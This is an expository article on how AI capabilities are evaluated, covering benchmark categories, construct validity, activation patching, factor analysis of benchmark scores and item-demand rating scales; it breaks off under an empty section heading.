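# Units of AI Capability Evaluation: Benchmark Categories and Mechanistically Defined Units

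## What counts as a capability, and what a unit of evaluation is

AI capability evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can and cannot do. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents, are usually tested with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use the scores to compare models, and governments have begun to rely on them too. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks in several key provisions.

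Evaluators usually group scores for individual test items under headings such as "reasoning", "coding" or "knowledge", and readers draw conclusions about the whole category. A unit of evaluation is whatever an evaluation assigns a score to. It can be a single benchmark, a broad category, a narrower ability, or a mechanism, meaning a part of a model's internal computation that researchers identify by altering it and observing what changes. Researchers disagree about which kind of unit best supports claims about models.

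### A high score in logic

Suppose a model scores well on a benchmark with "logic" in its name, and a public agency asks whether the model can check benefit applications against a list of eligibility rules. Both tasks consist of working out what follows from stated facts and rules, so it seems reasonable to say yes.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, tested an inference of this kind. They built problems from facts (Carlos is good at soccer) and rules (anyone good at soccer joins the soccer club), each with a query for the model to judge. Then they rewrote the rules using standard logical equivalences. "If A then B" became "either not A, or B"; other rewrites added a double negation or applied De Morgan's laws, which turn "not both" into "not the one or not the other". The facts, the query and the right answer stayed the same. OpenAI's o3, Google's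 Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B did well on the originals but lost up to 20 percentage points on a mixture of rewrites. Between 21.1% and 37.5% of their answers changed, roughly 20 points more than when a model answered the original problems twice. Putting the equivalence rules in the prompt barely helped. Gemini rose from 67.7% to 70.4% correct, and Qwen fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

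The rewrites may just be harder than the originals. Liu and colleagues respond by comparing two rewritten sets with each other. Between them, o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5% of problems and from wrong to right on 10.8%, whereas added difficulty should have produced mostly losses. This is a fair answer for the disagreement between rewrites, but a weaker one for the fall from the originals, which is mostly losses. Difficulty is a bigger worry in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-5's accuracy fell by an average of 27% on reworded puzzles. Some of the rewordings replaced "brother" with a chain of relatives running through a great-grandfather and a sister-in-law, and others replaced the numbers in a series with hash codes, so a model that fails those items has failed a different problem from the original.

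Stronger models have since overtaken all of these, so the figures don't show how well the best systems perform at the end of 2026. But the agency would have the same difficulty with newer figures, because it wants to know about something other than the score.

### Performance, capability, label and mechanism

*Performance* is which items a model got right with a particular prompt and settings. A *capability* is something the model would reliably succeed at under stated conditions, including on items nobody has given it yet. The *category label*, "logic" in this case, is a name evaluators chose for a group of tests. The *mechanism* is the computation that produced the answers.

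Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities, although users care whether a system can do mathematics and care little about its score on any one mathematics test. A benchmark score can overstate or understate a capability. For example, Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, cite evidence that GPT-4 had seen solutions to programming-contest problems in training and did much worse on problems it had not seen. Conversely, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that could not give its answer in the format a psychological test required, yet may have shown the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

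Two benchmarks labelled "reasoning" can measure largely different things. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks, 18.5% of which targeted reasoning. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

A list of inputs and outputs does not show what mechanism produced the outputs. Millière and Buckner observe that a person may pass a test by exercising the ability in question, while a model may pass the same test by reproducing patterns of words that go with correct answers.

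### What it means for a model to be able to do something

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), gives the fullest account of how to infer capability from performance. It adapts an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do X if they would do X when they tried. Most of the paper's argument explains why such an elaborate account is necessary.

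Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so the test needs many vases. It also has to allow for conditions, since repeated errors in a dark room wouldn't show that Kevin lacks the ability. This suggests a simple definition: a model can do X if it reliably does X in some set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that most practitioners use something like this definition, and that it is wrong. For example, Kevin might have memorised these particular vases, or he might be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but largely by using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion whose words mostly appeared in the premise. Its performance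 fell on examples built to defeat those shortcuts.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model is able to do X if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across test queries when the best explanation of its output is that it aims at doing X. Background conditions include the prompt and the settings for sampling an answer. They say a model is "trying" to do X when its output is best explained this way, but they attribute no will or desire to it.

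They make "trying" testable by changing the input. Take the question "What is 23 + 34?" and the answer 57. The output counts as an attempt at addition if it passes two checks:

- It changes when the sum changes, for instance when 24 replaces 23.
- It stays the same when only the wording changes, for instance to "the sum of 23 and 34".

If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer is correct but fails the first check. If the prompt instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to output 57, the answer fails the second check. To evaluate a model, an evaluator runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and determines whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set.

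Fine-tuning on human preferences makes a model much less likely to produce hate speech, but a clever prompt can often bring it back. The conditional analysis explains this well, since it implies that the training mostly changed how often the model tries to produce hate speech and left the capability in place.

Logic is a more awkward case. For the first check, *Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) provides edits to logic problems that change the correct answer. The equivalent rewrites by Liu and colleagues serve as the second check. But if an answer flips under an equivalent rewrite, the procedure counts it as a non-attempt and discards it. A model could flip on a third of its items and still score very well on the rest. Harding and Sharadin warn against ability claims where the model tries on only a narrow range of queries, but they set no threshold, so the evaluator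 has to decide how many discards are too many.

They also concede a harder case, in which training is so thorough that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it has lost the ability. To address this, they suggest requiring that some route to X be practically available to the model, which they measure by the probability that it produces the relevant outputs.

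Establishing that a model has a capability does not usually require looking inside it. Harding and Sharadin allow that if Kevin had a shortcut that gave the right verdict on every vase, he would still be able to detect forgeries. Two models could therefore share a capability but have quite different mechanisms. Internal evidence becomes necessary when behaviour can't settle what the output was aimed at. This can happen when two candidate abilities produce identical behaviour everywhere, or when, as in translation, almost any change to the input may be relevant, which leaves nothing to use in the second check.

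Millière and Buckner hold that serious research on what LLMs can do must also study how the models process information. The need for this depends largely on the question being asked. Whether a model understands other minds in the way people do is partly a question about how it gets its answers. The agency with its eligibility rules has no interest in the mechanism unless knowing it would help the agency foresee errors on applications it hasn't tested.

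### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe a personality trait directly. They say a good test needs construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues apply this idea to benchmarks by distinguishing the phenomenon, the task, and the metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. A benchmark's validity depends on how well its task and metric represent the phenomenon.

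A benchmark might borrow its questions from an exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence about arithmetic with large, untidy numbers, even if every question is sound and every answer is marked correctly. Tests designed for people carry a further risk. Millière and Buckner recount that GPT-3 matched nine-year-olds on stories about characters with false beliefs, then did much worse when another researcher made small changes to the stories. The original test was informative about children because of what psychologists already knew about them, and that knowledge may not apply to a language model.

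Several kinds of evidence can support a benchmark's validity. Its scores should agree with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity), diverge from tests of different abilities (discriminant validity), and predict later performance. Its items should also resemble the setting in which people will use the model. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence of validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

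### Inside the model: transformers, ablation and patching

Understanding mechanistic units requires some knowledge of a model's internal structure. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description that has become standard among people who study their internals. The model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a long list of numbers. This list is the starting value of the token's *residual stream*, a running total to which every later layer adds its output. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for each possible next token.

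Two kinds of component add to each token's stream. *Attention heads* move information from one token's stream to another's. Each layer runs several in parallel and sums their outputs. *MLP blocks* process each token's stream separately, using a large set of *neurons*, typically about four times as many as there are numbers in the stream. The model's *activations* are the values that all these parts take on a given input.

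To find out what a part does, researchers change its activations and look at the output. The crudest method is *ablation*, which switches the part off by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. But a part may matter for many reasons. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", it also has to detect that the text is in English and that it concerns a location, and ablating a part could disrupt any of this.

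*Activation patching* is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which the researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the output of one MLP block with the saved version. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that block carries information about the landmark. Language and sentence type are the same in both prompts, so they can't explain the change. The researcher repeats the second run, patching a different block each time, until every block has been tested.

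Copying activations from the altered prompt's run into the original run shows which parts are necessary for the behaviour, while copying in the other direction shows which are sufficient to restore it. If two heads must both work, breaking either one disrupts the behaviour, but restoring just one does nothing. If either head is enough alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking just one has no effect. In real models, some "backup" heads take over when researchers disable the head that normally does a job. One study measured this compensation at about 70% of the lost contribution, which makes the disabled head look less important than it is. These effects make it harder to identify a circuit, a set of parts that together account for some behaviour.

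### Four tests for a unit

A unit of evaluation should be stable under changes that shouldn't matter. Thatikonda and colleagues edited the logical operators in problems from FOLIO, a logic benchmark, without changing the correct answers. Gemma3-27B, a mid-sized open model, scored 81.2% before the edits and 82.1% after both one and two edits, but individual answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. (Problems with no further valid edit kept their original score, which makes the average look somewhat steadier.) Such an average is stable enough for ranking models but much less useful to an applicant whose case depends on a single answer. Internal units have a similar problem. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that the outcome of an intervention depends on the replacement value, the metric and the reference data, which researchers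 often leave unstated.

A score should have **specificity**, meaning that it reflects only the ability being tested. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 21.1% of benchmarks required output formats that can themselves be difficult for models. LogiQA poses logic problems as reading comprehension, so it may test reading as much as deduction. For an internal part of a model, the corresponding check is whether removing it harms the task in question more than other tasks. Without that comparison, a part that every task needs would look like a logic module.

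Kearns compares statistical models of capability partly by how well they predict scores on tests left out of the fitting. It is reasonable to expect any unit of evaluation to predict results on new inputs too, but this standard is hard for mechanisms to meet. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching results hold only for the kinds of prompts in the experiment, so a mechanism that explains a model's behavior on sentences about landmarks may not explain its behavior on other prompts.

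*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that institutions prepare a "Validity Case", which gives the evidence for each consequential claim about a system and limits reliance to what that evidence warrants. It denies that any universal accuracy threshold could set that limit. Knowing where something happens in a model doesn't automatically help either. Hase and colleagues, cited in *Size-Matched Nulls*, found that where tracing locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit. The agency's decision concerns a whole task, in which the model reads an application, picks out the relevant facts, applies the rules and perhaps flags a doubtful case. The agency needs to estimate how often that task would go wrong with rules as its own staff write them, and whether anyone would notice. A logic score or a circuit is useful to the agency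 to the extent that it improves this estimate.

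## Broad benchmark categories and what correlations between scores show

An evaluator produces a score for "coding" or "reasoning" by marking the model's answer to each item, averaging the marks into a benchmark score, and assigning the benchmark to that category. Evaluators often then combine many benchmark scores into one overall number. Each step discards detail, so broad scores are useful units only if the lost detail doesn't matter much. The main evidence on whether it matters comes from correlations between scores.

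### From items to a single number

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public reporting tool that shows these steps. The tool covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and gives every score a path with five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite that combines several benchmarks, the benchmark itself, a split (a subset such as algebra), and the metric. For example, one reported result is that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The path for this score runs from the MATH family, through a composite by the ranking company Artificial Analysis, to the benchmark MATH-500, then to its "advanced-math" split, and finally to accuracy. A reader who saw only "MATH" would not know that the score came from one subset of one version.

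Reuel and colleagues tag each benchmark with one or more of 18 categories adapted from an earlier taxonomy, and use the tags to filter and analyse the collection. Since a benchmark can carry several tags, two categories may contain some of the same benchmarks. This overlap would then account for part of any correlation between the categories' average scores.

The scores are often hard to check because only one party has reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

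Developers use looser labels. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 claims advances in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving, and improvements in mathematical and scientific reasoning. The product page for the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, shows what stands behind such headings. "Multidisciplinary reasoning" rests on a single test, Humanity's Last Exam. "Agentic coding", in which the model works through a programming task in many steps, rests on two, and so does "knowledge work":

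| Label | Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% |
| Agentic coding | FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 (rubric) | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 (Elo) | 1785 | 1800 | 1569 |
| Knowledge work | Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% |

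Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra on one coding benchmark and loses to it on the other, so a buyer can't tell from the category label which model codes better. Rankings can also depend on the metric within a single benchmark. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 when graders mark against a rubric but trails it on Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. But Fable 5.2 beats Astra in all five rows, so a broader score would be enough for a reader comparing only those two.

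The last step is to combine scores into an aggregate. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives the model 65 on the company's Intelligence Index, against a median of 40 for comparable models. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn that aggregate scores like this contain a lot of measurement noise, so it is unclear when a difference in rank reflects a difference in capability. Labels can also have practical consequences. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capability as "Critical" and says that it strengthened its protections accordingly.

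### One scale for many benchmarks

The main argument for broad units is that a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared pairs of benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Scores therefore correlate almost as strongly across categories as within them, which supports using an overall score more than it supports separate categories.

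Psychologists have known for over a century that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively. They call this pattern a positive manifold, and Charles Spearman explained it by a general factor, *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, finds a strong positive manifold in scores on 14 benchmarks from 39 models released between 2019 and 2025.

If one quantity accounts for most of the agreement, it should be possible to estimate it even when different models have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with a single equation:

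score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the score, from 0 to 1, that the equation predicts for model m on benchmark b.
- C_m is the model's capability, a single number.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope. A steep slope means that scores climb quickly once capability nears the difficulty. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard items has a shallow slope.
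- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The scale has no natural zero, since adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and it has no natural unit either. They therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, at difficulty 0 and slope 1.

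The original GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high setting has an estimated capability of 2.65. On WinoGrande, the equation gives GPT-4 σ(1.60), or 83%, and GPT-5 σ(2.65), or 93%. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with difficulty 2.5 and slope 3, GPT-4 should get σ(3 × (1.60 − 2.5)) = σ(−2.7), or 6%, and GPT-5 should get σ(3 × (2.65 − 2.5)) = σ(0.45), or 61%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 points on one test and 55 on the other, which is why raw percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare and the common scale helps.

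The assumption of a single capability is false, as Ho and colleagues say, but it works quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on average. Estimated capability also predicts an outside measure, the "time horizon" from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where capability accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

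SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, predicted results on METR's tasks worse than simply guessing the average, even though those are software tasks. The comparison isn't entirely fair to single benchmarks, because fewer models had scores on each of them. Six single benchmarks did beat the index, though with 13 models at most. Still, the result is a real success for the broad unit, because the narrower label looked more relevant to these tasks.

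Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version of this measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview mentions an internal variant. The index depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that if someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count twice, even though neither the questions nor the models had changed.

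### Claudiness

The equation's errors have a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. This suggests that the scores depend on more than one dimension of capability.

Principal components analysis (PCA) is a way to look for the others. The analyst starts with a table of models' benchmark scores and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. The second component is the weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The analyst can repeat this until no variation is left.

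Greg Burnham carried out this analysis in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores with nearest-neighbour estimates. These estimates follow patterns already in the data, so they may make the data look more orderly than they are. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. The twelve benchmarks with most of the weight all had weights between 0.19 and 0.30, so this component is close to a plain average.

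The second component had positive weights for tests of agents doing office work and operating computers, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It had negative weights for a video benchmark (−0.35), a visual physics test (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). Burnham thought a high score seemed to reflect being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics, and a colleague immediately identified the pattern as Claude. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

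When Burnham compared the components with those from random data of the same shape, the second, "Claudiness", was only borderline significant, but it does match Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding. It is an odd statistical unit because it summarises one company's priorities and is unlikely to correspond to a mechanism inside a model that makes it good at office software and bad at video.

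### Factor analysis, step by step

PCA divides up all the variation in a table, including whatever is peculiar to one test. Factor analysis tries to explain only what the tests share. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale the columns so that every test has the same average and spread.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests.
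3. Find a small number of unobserved quantities, called latent factors, that would produce these correlations. Each test gets a loading on each factor, which is a number for how strongly scores on the test go with that factor.
4. Decide how many factors to keep.
5. Choose one of the many equivalent solutions, usually one in which each test has large loadings on only a few factors. This is called rotation.
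6. Look at the tests with the largest loadings on each factor and give the factor a name.

Suppose an algebra test has a loading of 0.9 on a single shared factor and a coding test has a loading of 0.8. The expected correlation between the tests is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The factor accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in algebra scores, and the other 19% is unique to the algebra test. For many tests and factors, the same rule is R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ, where R is the table of correlations, Λ holds the loadings, and Ψ holds the variance unique to each test.

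Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, applied the method to 60 models and 44 tasks, averaging each task over three prompts. They kept eight factors, based on two criteria. Kaiser's rule keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than a single test does, and the second criterion was that the factors together should cover 85% of the variance. Two language models helped name the factors, which include "General NLU" (everyday language understanding), "Long-document comprehension", "Domain QA" (expert factual questions) and "Precision & fidelity".

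These factors don't match the usual labels. MNLI and QNLI both test whether one text follows from another, but they belong to different factors. MATH shares "Precision & fidelity" with SQuALity, a summarisation task, perhaps because both require exactness. GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, has its largest listed loading (0.46) on "Domain QA", alongside medical questions. Some factor names also have weak support; for example, no task has a loading above 0.38 on "Social / ethical judgment".

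Maimon and colleagues tested the factors' stability by refitting the analysis and measuring how far the factors turned, in degrees. Leaving out one task turned them by at most 2.4°, and leaving out a random 30% of the models turned them by less than 14°. Keeping only six or seven factors turned them by 43° to 60°, as some skills merged or disappeared. The factors are therefore fairly robust to losing data but much less robust to the choice of how many to keep, and Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the one correct number.

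Maimon and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a model's results from a few tasks. They left each of 20 models out of the analysis in turn and used its scores on 12 tasks to estimate its results on all the others. The error exceeded their limit for only one model, the small, older bloomz-1b7. They also compared the skill scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those ratings, while a simple average of the task scores reached about 0.86 and one question-answering task alone reached 0.97. Maimon and colleagues reply that Arena voters reward a narrow range of abilities, which is plausible. On this evidence, though, the skill scores' advantage is in describing models, since the simple average predicts the votes better.

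### When structure and prediction disagree

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid professional work, and leaderboards show them in their own columns. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asks whether these "economic" benchmarks measure anything that a general score misses. The data cover 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Four of the benchmarks are economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ³-Banking and τ²-Bench. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance and reports the two hypotheses that failed.

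In a structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. The first component accounts for as much variance as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks would separately, and no further factor exceeds what random data would produce. When Zhu forced the analysis to extract three factors, the economic benchmarks did group together, but the factors were strongly correlated and the loadings uncertain, so Zhu treats this grouping as exploratory.

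A predictive test hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the others explained 77% of the variance in the economic scores, and using three factors instead raised this to 81%. The squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), with each benchmark scaled to a variance of 1. So the benchmarks contain some structure that a single number doesn't capture, even though the structural test found one factor.

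Zhu explains the disagreement by the two tests' different thresholds. To count as a factor, a second dimension had to account for as much variance as 1.57 benchmarks, and the one in the data accounted for 0.91. A dimension well below that threshold can still produce a small but detectable improvement in prediction. The improvement appeared with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. The eleven predictors also included the other economic benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how well academic tests alone would have done.

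The result also doesn't justify the label "economic", because with the best-fitting method, three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks by slightly more, 0.048 on average. Zhu concludes that a single index captures most of what distinguishes models but that leaderboards should still publish the separate scores. This seems right, and the reason to publish them is that each benchmark carries some extra information, whatever group it belongs to.

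### Why scores might rise together

If a school tested all its pupils, from age five to sixteen, on spelling and the long jump, the scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at both, not because spelling and jumping use the same ability. Within a single class, the correlation might disappear.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to correlate highly when the models tested have a wide range of release dates. Epoch AI points out that METR's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and that models so far apart will come in the same order on almost any test. In Zhu's data, the main factor tracked release date closely. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the size of the drop is very uncertain with 96 configurations. Kearns made a similar adjustment for the size of models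 and their training, and according to Zhu the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

A good deal of correlation remains after both adjustments, and Burnham describes two possible worlds that could produce it. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at superficially unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He suggests testing an unusual ability that no developer has trained for and seeing whether it follows the general trend. This is difficult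 because outsiders don't know what developers have trained for.

The choice of models and tests also affects which factors appear. Kearns reports that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models, while Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance, plus one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The *ADELE technical blog*, which instead builds profiles from what each item demands, attributes such conflicts to the selection of models and tests. Two other studies are consistent with this explanation. Maimon's used Kaiser's rule to help select eight factors from 44 varied tasks, while Zhu's applied the same rule to twelve benchmarks on a recent leaderboard and found one factor.

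Another reason not to read factors as parts of a model is that factor analysis works on differences between models. If every model in a sample multiplied equally well, multiplication would contribute nothing to any factor, though each model would still need some way of doing it. Two abilities that always improve together will look like one factor even if they use different computations. Testing whether two scores depend on the same parts of a model requires a different kind of experiment, such as removing parameters and seeing which scores fall.

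A general score can still predict well whether the correlations come from one deep ability or from many separate training projects, so a buyer who needs a shortlist can rely on the results of Ho and colleagues or of Zhu in either case. The cause matters when the model or the task is unlike those in the sample. A high index would be good evidence about a task that no developer had prepared for if the cause were one deep ability, but poor evidence if it were separate training projects. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may get a low index despite being very capable in their domain. The agency with its eligibility rules could sensibly use a general index to decide which models to try, but it would still have to measure their error rates on its own applications.

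### Stating a theory of capability

All of these methods assume something about how ability produces scores. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state that assumption, because the same answers can support different estimates under different theories. Evaluators who report average accuracy are using classical test theory, in which an observed score is the true score plus random error and every item counts equally. Item response theory accounts for each item's difficulty, using a formula much like the one in the Rosetta Stone paper. In Jo and Wilson's experiment, one model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the task with easier questions.

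Other theories divide ability into skills, and the evaluator has to specify which skills each item needs. For example, a model needs addition and subtraction to answer "3 + 4 − 1". Suppose a model with the necessary skills gets such items right 90% of the time, allowing for slips, and a model without them guesses right 25% of the time. Under an "all" rule, which requires every listed skill, a model that can add but not subtract should score 25%. Under an "any" rule, which requires only one of them, the same model should score 90%. An evaluator who observes a score of 90% would credit the model with both skills under the "all" rule, but could conclude only that it has at least one under the "any" rule.

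Jo and Wilson show a similar effect with real answers from seven small open models. Three of their tasks bear on "social reasoning": picking out the sarcastic one of two statements, judging how a typical person would answer questions about causes and intentions, and choosing the film most similar to four others. In one analysis, poor film recommendations could only be explained by weak social reasoning. A second analysis included another skill, "world knowledge", which affected the film and causation tasks directly and also influenced social reasoning. Poor recommendations could then be explained by a model not knowing the films, while its better results on sarcasm counted in favour of its social reasoning. The estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher in the second analysis, although the models' answers were the same.

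Jo and Wilson drew up both skill structures themselves as demonstrations and don't say which is correct, but an experiment could test this. If the problem is a lack of knowledge about the films, describing each film in the prompt should help.

Jo and Wilson also consider the objection that benchmarks are engineering tools, and that a rough score is good enough if it correlates with later performance. A related view holds that predicting real-world outcomes matters more than interpreting the score. Jo and Wilson accept that prediction matters, but reply that people reuse scores to make claims about scientific progress or safety, and those claims depend on what the score means. They ask evaluators to report what a higher score is supposed to mean, what structure they assume in the tasks, and which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and to repeat the analysis under another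 plausible theory where possible. In Jo and Wilson's own data, classical test theory and item response theory ranked the models in mostly the same order, so a claim about which model is better would usually have survived such a check, but a claim about how much social reasoning a model has would not.

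## Ability profiles built from what test items demand

To measure a model's social reasoning, an evaluator needs to know how much social reasoning each test item requires. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate existing benchmark items by how much they demand of various abilities. They then estimate the level of demand at which each model starts to fail. Unlike in factor analysis, the researchers choose the abilities in advance, and a model's levels depend only on its own answers.

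### Rating the items

Eleven of the 18 scales cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, and modelling what other people believe and want. Five cover knowledge: natural, applied, formal and social sciences, plus everyday knowledge. The last two cover things that make an item harder without requiring more ability. *Atypicality* is how unlikely it is that the item already appears on the internet or in textbooks, where a model could have memorised it. *Volume* reflects how long a competent person would need, much like METR's time horizon. Ten easy additions marked as a single item have a high volume but demand no more arithmetic skill than one addition. Zhou and colleagues also record a nineteenth number, *unguessability*, which is the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing. This is 75% for a question with four options.

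Each of the 18 scales has a rubric that describes the ability and each level from 0 to 5+, with three example items per level. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues estimated from education statistics that about one person in 10^(*l*−1) can answer a question at level *l*, which is nearly everyone at level 1, one in 10 at level 2, and one in 1,000 at level 4. They extended this rule of thumb to the other scales so that level 4 in logic would be comparable with level 4 in chemistry, and left proper calibration to future work.

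One of Zhou and colleagues' examples fits the rule badly. In the Sally–Anne test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. They suggest that this may be level 4 for modelling minds, which only one person in 1,000 should pass, yet most five-year-olds pass. Comparing two models on one scale is therefore safer than comparing one model's levels on two scales.

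Rating thousands of items by hand would take too long, so GPT-4o applied the rubrics. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 items and dropped those that GPT-4o classed as mislabelled, subjective or ambiguous, and those where two AI graders disagreed on whether an answer was right. The resulting collection, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and 289,944 ratings.

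To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated 50 items per scale, with three people on each item, and discussed any large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. All five raters co-wrote the paper, so the check doesn't show that outsiders would read the rubrics the same way. The results don't seem to be specific to GPT-4o, since ratings from DeepSeek-V3, another company's model, agreed with the human consensus almost as well (0.83) and were about as useful for prediction.

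### What the benchmarks demand

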